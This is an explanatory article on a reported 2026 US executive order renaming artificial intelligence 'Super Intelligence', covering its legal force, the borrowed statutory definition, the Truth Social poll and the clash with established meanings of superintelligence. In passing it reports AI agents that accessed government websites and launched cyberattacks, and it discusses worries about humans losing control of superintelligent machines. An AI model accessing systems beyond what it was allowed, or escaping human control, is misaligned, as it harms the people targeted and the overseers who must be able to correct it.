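# Executive Order 14434: the US Government's Renaming of Artificial Intelligence as "Super Intelligence"

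## Events before the order and the legal terms needed to read it

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites and reports. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by lawyers at the Washington firm Wiley, explains that SI covers the same technology that federal law already defines as AI. Earlier that day, Trump had hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House. Executives of six companies joined him in signing a voluntary safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump also signed a separate order on America.gov, a new website for federal services.

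### From the UN speech to the White House lunch

Trump announced the name on Tuesday, September 22, a week before signing the order, in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. The 37-minute speech also covered Iran, Ukraine, Venezuela and the failings of the UN. According to the Reuters account in The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026), Trump said that the US government would use the term "super intelligence", repeated his view that warnings about AI safety are a hoax, and added that law enforcement agencies would rein in the industry if needed. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that he hoped documents in the rest of the world would adopt the term too. Stan could find no official transcript that day, and news outlets' transcriptions differ in places, so Trump's exact words at the UN are less certain than the text of the order.

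Some reports date the speech to September 23. The time difference may explain part of the confusion, since it was already past midnight in Singapore when The Straits Times first published its story. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also addressed the UN Security Council about AI, in a speech that Wiley's lawyers date to September 23.

American diplomats were first instructed to adopt the new name by email, on the day of Trump's speech. The speech and the email were the only basis for the renaming until the executive order a week later. During that week, Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Of more than 50,000 votes, 65% went to "super intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The poll had no option to keep the old name, and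 Trump had already told the General Assembly which of the two new names he preferred.

AI was politically charged that month for reasons mostly unrelated to its name. Less than a week before the UN speech, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who did much of the early work on neural networks, told senators that Congress had about a year to act. There had also been disclosures about misbehaving AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. *Trump Renames AI ‘Super Intelligence’ in New Executive Order* (Williams, 2026) mentions agents that had accessed government websites and started cyberattacks, and whistleblowers whose warnings about weak oversight Trump dismissed as exaggerated. Politico's reporters, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), called the renaming an effort to rebrand AI "amid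 calls to rein in its development". That is their interpretation of Trump's motive, and the White House gave other reasons.

The risks of AI were also the announced subject of the September 29 lunch, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). Open Magazine's *Artificial No More, Donald Trump Renames AI ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) reports that Trump told his guests the technology was "much bigger than the Internet" and talked about safety, national security and the demands data centers make on nearby towns. Vice President JD Vance also spoke that day, in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

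Trump signed the renaming order some hours after the lunch. The White House published the text online as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) at 5:17 p.m. Washington time, and its press staff posted a *Fact Sheet* (2026) about it four minutes later.

The accord is a separate document from the executive order. Trump posted two pages on Truth Social that carried his signature and those of six executives: Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Sundar Pichai (Google). Williams links to this post as the companies' agreement, and Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, also treats the accord as separate. Stanciuc took the pages for part of the order, but Williams and Compton are almost certainly right, because an executive order needs only the president's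 signature and company executives cannot add to it.

### The America.gov order

Executive Order 14432, the other order on digital government from that day, concerns a website. *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump signed it at the launch of America.gov, which he presented with Joe Gebbia, the government's Chief Design Officer. Visitors can type a question into a box, and Gebbia told the audience that visitors do not need to log in and that the site does not track them.

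The text Trump signed covers much more than a question box. Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026), a post on a wry blog about federal paperwork, gives the fullest account of it. Agencies must connect services with more than 100,000 users a year to the site, but tax filing, the military and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The General Services Administration, which runs shared services for the rest of the government, must build in Login.gov, the existing federal sign-in system, so that people can use one account across agencies. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, has 90 days, until late December 2026, to issue detailed instructions.

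Trump's order promises that the portal will not create a central federal system of records about Americans. The blog's author sees a gap in this promise. A single login that opens records at many agencies differs from a central store of records, and the order has no rule on what logs that login may leave behind. The author calls this an inference, and it seems a fair one from the text, though the budget office could still close the gap in its instructions.

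The America.gov order has a minor bearing on the renaming because it uses the new term. One clause contains a pledge that any "super intelligence" working with the portal will be accurate, reliable and transparent. The White House had already put the term into an order on another subject by the day agencies learned that they had to change their terminology.

### What each kind of document can do

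The events of that week involve documents with very different legal force. A reader who mistakes a fact sheet for an order, or an order for a statute, will greatly overestimate the effect of the renaming.

| Document | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or by a two-thirds vote of both houses over a veto | Everyone it covers, including the president | Congress, with a new statute; the courts, if it violates the Constitution |
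| Regulation | A federal agency, using power that a statute gives it | The people, companies and public bodies it covers | The agency, usually by the same public procedure; Congress; the courts |
| Executive order | The president | Executive departments and agencies | The same president or a later one; Congress, within its own powers; the courts |
| Fact sheet | White House or agency staff | Nobody | The office that issued it |
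| Agency cable | A department, most often the State Department, writing to its posts abroad | The department's own staff | The department or the president |
| Voluntary accord | The parties that sign it | The signatories, by their word only | Any signatory, for itself, by walking away |

The most important statute here is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which contains the definition of AI that Trump's order borrows. Lawyers cite the definition as 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), meaning title 15 of the United States Code, section 9401, paragraph 3. The notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* date the act to January 1, 2021. Congress had included it in a large defense bill, which Trump vetoed during his first term for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode the veto. Because the definition is part of a statute, no president can rewrite it alone.

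An agency can make a regulation only where Congress has given it the power to do so. The usual procedure is slow. Officials publish a draft in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, take public comments, and then issue a final version that has the force of law. They normally have to repeat these steps to repeal it.

An executive order skips all of this and takes effect, within limits, when the president signs it. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains that each order carries a number, cites the authority on which the president relies, and appears in the Federal Register. Order 14434 appeared there on October 2, three days after Trump signed it. He signed his previous large order on AI, number 14409, on June 2, and the Federal Register printed it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on June 5, also three days later.

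In practice, an executive order is a set of assignments from the president to the people who work under him. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress, lists the June order's tasks, each with a responsible office and a due date. One committee had 30 days to prioritize the security of the most sensitive government networks. An official who ignores such a task answers to the president. Private citizens can rarely sue over it, because most executive orders end with a clause that denies outsiders any enforceable right.

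An executive order cannot amend a statute. In September 2025, Trump wanted to rename the Department of Defense the Department of War. Congress had set the department's name by statute, so his order could only add the new name as what the Congressional Research Service calls a "secondary designation", for use alongside the legal one. Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Order 14434 as telling agencies to make the switch "to the maximum extent permitted by law", a stock phrase that allows for the same limit. Officials must still use the words "artificial intelligence" where a statute requires them.

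Executive orders are also easy to reverse. President Joe Biden built his AI policy largely on an order of October 2023. Trump revoked it in his first days back in office in January 2025, and later described it in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". A future president could restore the term "artificial intelligence" just as quickly. If Congress wrote "Super Intelligence" into a statute, however, that president would need Congress to remove it.

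The remaining documents have less legal force or none. A fact sheet summarizes the order for the press and the public, and where their wording differs, the order prevails. A cable is an official message from a department to its embassies and consulates. Diplomats must follow it as employees, but it has no authority over foreign governments or American companies. The email of September 22 was the same kind of internal instruction.

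The accord depends on the good faith of the companies that signed it. Williams reports it as a "morally binding" agreement, which is much weaker than a legally binding one. Congress did not vote on the accord and no agency turned it into a rule, so a company would not owe a fine or lose a license just for breaking its promises. Older law, such as negligence or consumer protection law, might still make a company liable for breaking a public promise.

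## What Executive Order 14434 says

Order 14434 opens with a statement of purpose, which Giella (2026) quotes at length in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. According to the statement, American companies' technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the old name appeared. It describes frontier systems, the most capable current ones, as going beyond imitating or automating separate parts of human thinking to also help people make discoveries in science and medicine. The statement ends with the claim that these systems, as they get better, "increasingly represent" more than just artificial intelligence, namely "a new era of Super Intelligence".

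The word "increasingly" lets the White House describe a trend without claiming that any existing system is a superintelligence in the researchers' sense, which is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

The order's purpose statement doesn't direct anyone to act. Officials and judges may use such a statement to interpret an unclear provision elsewhere in an order, but this one would mislead them about scope because it concerns frontier systems, while the instructions cover every system that federal law counts as AI. Most of those systems are nothing like a frontier model.

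### What agencies must write, and where

Stanciuc reports an unusually strong policy statement that the government will no longer recognize the old term wherever the rule applies. Compton more mildly calls SI the government's "preferred term". Stanciuc's version is closer to the instruction, because agencies cannot choose between the two names where the order applies. But officials can hardly follow the policy literally, because they administer statutes that contain the old term and receive letters, bids and grant applications from people who are not required to use the new one. Even the order's definition of SI depends on the words "artificial intelligence".

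The practical reading of the order is that agencies will stop using the old name in their own new writing. Dickey's *AI by any other name* lists the order's main points for people who manage privacy and AI rules inside organizations. The list does not include a power to reject other people's documents because they say "AI".

The instruction covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents. Wiley's lawyers expect the new name to appear in guidance and in solicitations, the notices in which agencies invite companies to bid for contracts. New regulations also seem to be covered, since they are not statutes. But an agency writing a rule under a statute about "artificial intelligence" may have good reason to keep the statute's term, so that nobody can argue that the rule is about something else.

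These requirements apply "to the maximum extent permitted by law", so an agency must use the new name except where a statute sets the wording. For example, the chapter of federal law that defines AI also provides for a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. Officials may describe the committee's work as advice on SI, but they cannot rename the committee.

Stanciuc seems to read too much into the phrase by taking it as an admission that the order may not reach very far. No statute sets the wording of most press releases, speeches and web pages about AI, so agencies can lawfully change nearly all of them.

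The change is not retroactive. Wiley's lawyers list earlier regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants and technical documents among the items it leaves unchanged, and Dickey adds that agencies need not rewrite historical documents. A research grant from August 2026 therefore keeps its wording, as does Trump's June order on AI. An agency can still put the new name into an old document through a later action, such as amending a contract.

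Websites are the least clear case, because the order covers them, but a page from 2024 is also an earlier document. The natural solution is to update the pages an agency still maintains and leave archived pages alone, though each agency has to decide which pages belong in which group.

### The definition of Super Intelligence

Trump's order uses the existing legal definition of AI, defining SI as the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). His January 2025 order on AI, number 14179, takes its definition from the same paragraph, as the copy on the government's GovInfo site shows, so the two orders use different names for the same systems.

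The statutory definition has two sentences, the first about what a system can do and the second about how it works. Applying them to an ordinary spam filter and a frontier model shows how much they cover.

Email services have used the kind of spam filter in this example for more than twenty years. It learns from messages that users have already sorted. Suppose the word "lottery" occurs in 5% of junk messages and 0.1% of wanted ones. Finding the word in a new message then multiplies the odds that the message is junk by 50 (5 divided by 0.1). The filter multiplies the ratios for many words together, and if the final odds are high enough, it moves the message to the junk folder.

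A frontier model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its developers set the weights by training it on enormous amounts of text and other data. It can write software, analyze a scientific paper or carry out a long task on a computer.

The table takes the statute's wording from Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* and applies it to both systems piece by piece.

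| Wording of the statute | Spam filter | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| "a machine-based system that can" | Software on a mail server | A neural network running in a data center |
| "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | Keep junk out of the inbox | Complete the task that a user sets, within limits that the developer sets |
| "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" | Predicts whether a message is junk and picks a folder for it | Predicts text, recommends a course of action, picks the next step in a task |
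| "influencing real or virtual environments" | Changes what the user sees in the inbox | Changes files and websites, and affects what people do |
| "use machine and human-based inputs to" | Incoming mail, and users' earlier sorting | Data from other software, and people's writing and instructions |
| "perceive real and virtual environments" | Scans each message | Takes in text, images and the results of its own actions |
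| "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner" | Turns word counts into probabilities | Turns training data into weights |
| "use model inference to formulate options for information or action" | Applies the probabilities to a new message | Applies the weights to a new request |

Both systems fit every line. In the first sentence, which takes up the first four rows, a few small words make the definition broad. "Can" refers to an ability, so a system counts even while nobody is using it. "Or" means that one kind of output is enough, so software that only makes predictions is AI even if a person makes every decision. "Influencing" has no minimum, so rearranging a single inbox qualifies.

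The second sentence may set further conditions that a system has to meet, or it may only describe how AI systems usually work. The difference matters for very simple software. A filter that blocks every address on a hand-typed list makes decisions, so it fits the first sentence. But it never builds a model through automated analysis, so it would fall outside the definition if the second sentence is a condition. The filter that learns from sorted mail meets the definition on either reading.

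The definition depends on the kind of output a system produces, not on how well it performs. A spam filter that sends half of a user's wanted mail to the junk folder is SI, and so is the most capable model in the world. A spreadsheet that adds up a column of any length probably falls outside the definition, because a sum is not a prediction, a recommendation or a decision.

The definition of SI sets no numerical threshold, whether for computing power, test scores or anything else. By contrast, Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits, which Counsel Stack also reproduces, defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI and related computing.

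The phrase "human-defined objectives" doesn't fit the new name well, because it describes a tool that works toward goals people have given it. Many readers will take "super intelligence" to mean a machine that chooses its own goals, and such a machine would fit this definition less clearly than the spam filter does. The goals its developers used in training would probably bring it within the definition, but Congress plainly had a more obedient machine in mind.

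The order's term "Super Intelligence" sounds the same as "superintelligence", which Giella notes the technology industry usually writes as one word. The capital letters and the space distinguish the two terms in writing.

### Sixty days to draft a new definition

The borrowed definition may be temporary. Trump gave Michael Kratsios, Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, 60 days to propose legislative language, consulting the heads of other agencies as appropriate. According to Dickey's summary, Kratsios is to address a federal definition of SI, possible changes by Congress to statutes that now mention AI, and any further steps the executive branch should take. Wiley's lawyers say the assignment extends to the statutory definition of AI, so Kratsios may propose changing or replacing the wording in the table above.

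Legislative language is text that Congress could put into a bill. Kratsios can write it, but a member of Congress has to introduce it, and it doesn't change any statute until it becomes law.

The assignment gives him wide latitude. At a minimum, he could keep the wording of section 9401(3) and replace only the name, which would make systems already covered, such as the spam filter, SI by statute. He could also replace the wording. Any federal program that takes its scope from section 9401(3) could then grow or shrink, depending on which systems the new text included.

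Kratsios could also leave the definition of AI alone and define SI separately, perhaps as systems above a certain level of capability. That would match the order's purpose statement, which refers to frontier systems, much better than the current definition does. It would also undercut the order's main instruction, because agencies now have to write "SI" for systems of every kind and would need to return to "AI" for those below the threshold.

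Wiley's lawyers think the draft will probably build on Kratsios's September speech to the UN Security Council. In it, he presented SI as a source of economic growth and scientific discovery, and argued against new international governance structures that could constrain innovation. He also described American work on model testing, cybersecurity and law enforcement against harmful uses.

The lawyers name several laws that the draft may affect, including the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which is the source of the present definition, and the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds semiconductor manufacturing and research. They also mention the legal authority for AI standards work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and for research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. This list helps show where a new definition would matter.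 The speech is weaker evidence of what the definition would be, because the themes the lawyers describe are about policy and would not help a drafter decide which systems to include.

The 60 days ended on November 28, 2026. It is not clear whether Kratsios had delivered a draft by then. Dickey summarizes the task as submitting the language, which a presidential adviser can do without publishing it. On December 6, Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the meaning of SI, but that is weak evidence either way, because a draft alone would not change the definition.

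Trump's earlier deadlines on AI offer some guidance. Order 14179 gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and the new versions came out about ten days late. It also set a 180-day deadline for a national AI action plan, which the White House published a day late. But the administration could put these documents into effect itself, whereas a draft bill often stays private while officials look for sponsors in Congress.

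Support in Congress may be hard to find. Giella quotes a December 1 post in which Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, guaranteed that Congress would not call AI "SI" from next year. He made an exception for a frontier language model that is close to "the high bar of super intelligence" or has reached it. His guarantee is one member's prediction, but his exception depends on capability, which suggests that members like him would resist a separate definition for the most advanced systems less than a simple change of name.

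### The closing provisions

Trump's AI orders end with nearly the same set of clauses, and Order 14434 very likely does too. Counsel Stack reproduces the version in Order 14179, where one clause preserves the powers that Congress has given to agencies and the budget office's functions in "budgetary, administrative, or legislative proposals". The mention of legislative proposals would matter for Kratsios, because the budget office normally reviews the administration's draft bills before they go to Congress, and a new definition of SI would probably need that review too.

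Another clause makes the order subject to applicable law and to the availability of appropriations, meaning money that Congress has approved. An executive order cannot create its own budget, so agencies have to pay for revising their websites and templates out of funds they already have. A small office with many old pages therefore has a practical reason to go slowly.

The order gives outsiders no enforceable rights. For example, a company could not use it to sue an agency for writing "AI" in a new report, and a member of the public could not use it to make Kratsios submit his draft.

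## The administration's case for the new name

Trump disliked the word "artificial" long before he replaced it. At a technology summit in July 2025, he said AI was "not artificial" but "genius", according to Worthy News' *Trump Unveils Bold AI Action Plan to Cement U.S. Dominance*. Fourteen months later, he complained at the United Nations that the word makes the technology "sound fake, and it is not fake", and called "super" the "much more accurate term" (transcript in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

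"Artificial" can describe something real that people made, like artificial light, or an imitation, like artificial flowers. Computer scientists use the word in the first sense. Trump objects that many listeners hear the second and conclude that the intelligence is fake. Those listeners might underestimate software that has already gained access to government websites on its own, so people who fear AI have some reason to share his complaint, even though he made it in praise of the technology.

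The complaint is a reason to drop "artificial" but not to choose "super". "Machine intelligence" would also avoid suggesting that the intelligence is fake, and it makes no claim about how capable a system is. The White House needed a separate argument about capability to justify "super".

### Imitation and the 1955 name

According to Stanciuc, the White House objects in its fact sheet that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking. In the order, it adds that frontier systems "amplify human ingenuity and unlock new forms of creativity". Programs that predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence are a good example of AI that does more than copy, because no biologist can work out such a shape just by thinking. These programs are specialized tools, though, and not the general systems the White House has in mind.

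The origin of the old name gives this argument some support. John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, coined "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 grant proposal, written with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, for a two-month workshop at Dartmouth in the summer of 1956. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the name a marketing term from the start. McCarthy needed a label that would tie together very different research problems, appeal to a funder, and set the project apart from cybernetics, the related field associated with the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The proposal rested on a conjecture that every feature of intelligence could be described so precisely that "a machine can be made to simulate it". Simulating human intelligence is close to the copying criticized in the fact sheet.

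The idea of machines imitating people is older than the name "artificial intelligence." In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation. In one of his sample exchanges, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, and answers 105,621 instead of 105,721. Turing probably meant the delay and the mistake to make the player seem human, since a fast, correct answer would give a machine away. His game rewards a machine for hiding what it does better than people, so it is a poor guide to what today's systems are good for.

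But the 1955 proposal also weakens the order's claim that current technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the name came into use. Today's systems do far more than any computer of 1955 could, but the proposal set no upper limit on what machines might do. McCarthy and his co-authors thought that a machine could reproduce every feature of intelligence, and their list of research topics included "self-improvement" by machines.

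### Complaints from within the field

Some early researchers disliked the name too. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose checkers program learned from experience, thought that "artificial" made the work sound phony, which is almost exactly Trump's objection. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who brought a working reasoning program to the Dartmouth workshop, preferred "complex information processing", but the phrase never caught on.

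The fact sheet's objection to imitation also has a parallel in recent research. In *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, Eikelboom and colleagues (2021) argue that human intelligence is only one of many possible forms of general intelligence. They expect AI systems to have fundamentally different abilities from biological systems for the time being, and they warn against treating human-like intelligence as the field's gold standard. However, they are criticizing a way of thinking about AI, and they use the term "artificial intelligence" throughout.

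Other critics object to the word "intelligence", which Trump kept. In 2018, when AI systems were much weaker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote that deep learning, the method behind most current AI, had produced machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence". *Deep learning has given us machines with truly impressive abilities* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) featured the line as a quote of the day in November 2026.

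Bender's main complaint is that the name "artificial intelligence" covers unrelated technologies, such as chess programs, machine translation and face-matching software. She argues that giving them all one name suggests a single technology that can do everything. Trump's order applies the new name to the same technologies, so her complaint applies at least as strongly to "Super Intelligence". Neither her objections to the old name nor Pearl's support this replacement.

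### American leadership

Trump also presented the name as suitable for a race he expects the United States to win. He told the General Assembly that whoever wins SI "wins", and he claimed that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". He compared the technology's importance to that of the Industrial Revolution and promised to "encourage it, not rein it in", while the Department of Justice watched it closely. On this view, an impressive name helps because the government wants the public, investors and foreign customers to be enthusiastic.

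Trump's officials have since used the name in the same way. In his Security Council speech, Kratsios linked SI to national competitiveness and promoted American SI technology, according to Wiley's lawyers. The White House web page *Lead the World in SI* credits Trump with restoring American leadership in technology and describes "a new era of American ingenuity".

The administration weakened this case by making it for years under the old name, without acting as though that name was holding the country back. When Trump launched his AI Action Plan in July 2025, Worthy News quoted him as promising to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". The plan also had "AI" in its title.

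In the same speech, Trump rejected international supervision of AI as a "globalist scheme", as The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports. The grander name could even work against that policy, because people who accept that a technology is "super" may well want more supervision of it.

Trump was unsure whether the name would catch on. "Let's see if I have any power," he told the General Assembly. "Maybe I do and maybe I don't."

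### The Truth Social poll

Trump first asked his followers about a new name on Saturday, September 19, three days before the UN speech. *Trump Polls Public on Renaming Artificial Intelligence* (Morales, 2026) lists the options as "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence. "Super" was not among them. "Supreme" angered some of his religious followers, and Trump moved to correct the poll on Sunday, according to Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026).

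In the two-option poll, "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc dates this poll after the UN speech, but it may have been the corrected version of Saturday's poll. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026), published the morning after the speech, already describes the new name as backed by Trump's polls. The timing determines whether Trump's followers picked the name before he announced it or voted on a choice he had already made in public.

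In either case, the result shows little about what Americans want, because the people who voted use Trump's social network, saw his post and cared enough to respond. More votes from such people would not make the sample more typical of the country. The margin of error on a 65% result from 50,000 people would be about 0.4 percentage points only if pollsters had drawn them at random from the whole population.

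The lack of an option to keep "artificial intelligence" is just as serious a problem. If 800 of 1,000 voters want to keep that name but vote anyway, and 65% of them find "super" less bad than "superior", "super" gets 520 of their votes. If the 200 who want a change split the same way, "super" gets another 130, for a total of 65%, even though 80% of voters opposed both names. The actual poll provides no way to distinguish this situation from one in which everyone wanted a change.

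A vote can reasonably help to choose a name that people like, but it cannot settle Trump's claim that "super" describes the technology more accurately, because that depends on what the systems can do. Turing opened his 1950 paper by calling it absurd to use "a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll" to answer whether machines can think.

### How technology executives responded

Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Trump Order Renames "Artificial Intelligence" as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) summarizes a WIRED column critical of the executives' reaction. The columnist wrote that billionaires who had talked obsessively about AI for years meekly went along with the change, and that their silence let Trump claim their blessing. The columnist also thought Trump clearly expects private companies to adopt the name.

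An AI executive's silence about the new name is weak evidence of approval. AI companies want federal contracts, data center permits and favorable export rules, so executives who think the name is silly have good reasons not to tell the president. Those who like it or don't care might be equally quiet.

The six executives who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence went somewhat further than staying silent about the new name, since it appears in the accord's title. But the accord is about safety commitments, and few executives would refuse to sign such a document at the White House because of its title. Their signatures show that they were willing to use the term on that occasion. Endorsing it would mean saying that the new name is better, or choosing to use it for their companies' own products without a president's request.

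### Whether a name changes attitudes to AI

The administration's case depends on the assumption that a better name will improve people's opinion of the technology. The Truth Social poll cannot confirm this, because respondents said which name they preferred, not what they thought of AI.

An experiment could test whether the old name puts people off. Two groups would read the same description of a smart television, except that only one version would include the words "artificial intelligence". If readers of that version were less willing to buy the television, the result would fit Trump's complaint but not prove him right, because the cause could be either the word "artificial" or people's existing beliefs about AI, which they would soon hold about SI as well.

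In a more direct test, researchers would ask a random half of a national sample about "artificial intelligence" and the other half about "super intelligence", with the same description of the systems, and compare the answers. With 1,000 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4.5 percentage points. The word "super" might make people more hopeful, but it might also frighten those who already worry about losing control of AI.

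In his UN speech, Trump mocked environmentalists for changing "global warming" to "climate change", and the new name had plainly not made him take their warnings more seriously. The name "super intelligence" may likewise fail to win over people who distrust AI companies.

Because Trump has attached himself so closely to the new name, Americans' reactions to it may depend partly on what they think of him.

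## The case that "superintelligence" already means something else

The morning after Trump's UN speech, Tech Times UK objected that his new name for AI was already taken. "Superintelligence" described hypothetical machines that exceed people across a broad range of tasks, and no existing product did so. The overlap matters beyond research because tens of thousands of people have signed a petition to prohibit superintelligence, and a bill in Congress would ban it. Using the same word for existing AI could confuse people about what the petition and the bill would prohibit.

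### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that plays chess better than any person but cannot write a letter does not meet this definition. Neither does a machine that does everything better than the average person but worse than the best specialist in each field.

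Good used the definition to argue for what he called an "intelligence explosion":

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore a better designer than the people who built it, and could design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine would be a better designer still, so the process would repeat and leave human intelligence far behind.

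I. J. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Most later worries about superintelligence are about whether a machine would meet that condition.

The weak point is step 4, which Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. Each machine may design a better successor, but the gains may shrink. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability. If every machine designs a successor 50% better than itself, the tenth successor scores about 5,800. If the first gain is 50 points and each later gain is half the one before, the scores run 150, 175, 187.5 and never reach 200. Each generation might also need new chips and months of experiments. Good gave a reason to think an explosion is possible, but his argument doesn't show how large or how fast it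 would be.

### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did the most to make that the usual word. He defined it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" is slightly weaker than Good's "all", since a system could have a few odd weaknesses and still qualify. The definition does not require consciousness or any particular goals.

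Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would finish four years of doctoral research in about three and a half hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing thinker or organization across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. Bostrom compared this gap to the one between people and animals such as chimpanzees.

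All three forms require breadth. A pocket calculator does arithmetic millions of times faster than a person, but it is not a speed superintelligence because it can't do anything else.

### Narrow and general superhuman systems

In 2023, a group at Google DeepMind that included co-founder Shane Legg turned this point about breadth into a scale. Their paper, *Levels of AGI*, rates a system separately on how well it performs and how general it is. The performance levels start at "Emerging", for a system about as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system matches the top 10%, and a "Virtuoso" system matches the top 1%. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

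The DeepMind group rated the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure program AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow, because each does one kind of task. They reserved the term "artificial superintelligence" for a system that is superhuman across a wide range of nonphysical tasks, including learning new skills, and they knew of none. In 2023, they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as general but only "Emerging."

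On this scale, a mediocre spam filter and an artificial superintelligence are at opposite corners, yet both are SI under Trump's order.

### How AI companies use the word

AI companies adopted the word to describe their goals and occasionally to warn of risks. When OpenAI set up a research team in July 2023 to work out how people could control superintelligence, it wrote that such systems could lead to the "disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team, left OpenAI the following year and started a company called Safe Superintelligence.

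Meta has used the word more optimistically. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg gathered the company's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs and promised "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their goals and be better friends. This is closer to marketing for a very good assistant than to Bostrom's definition. But Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently used the word in the older sense. He wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", as Giella reports.

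According to Giella, the companies' definitions vary but typically refer to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. In the usual order of milestones, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) puts superintelligence after artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could equal human reasoning.

### The petition for a prohibition

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence appeal. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people signed it. Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry were among the first, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence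 Ban* (2025).

According to an introductory paragraph, superintelligence "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is nearly Bostrom's definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty aimed at much the same thing, AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks".

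If "superintelligence" in the appeal had the order's meaning, the signatories would be asking for a halt to all AI development. An email company could not train a better spam filter until scientists agreed that it was safe and the public approved. The appeal would also contradict its own introduction, which begins by welcoming AI tools that may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". Its claim that leading companies aim to build superintelligence "in the coming decade" would make no sense, because those companies have been selling AI for years.

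The difference matters most to people who see the appeal in a headline or a poll question. If they think "super intelligence" means ordinary AI, they will read the appeal as a demand to ban software that most Americans use, and may reject it without learning what the signatories fear.

### The Casar-Sanders bill

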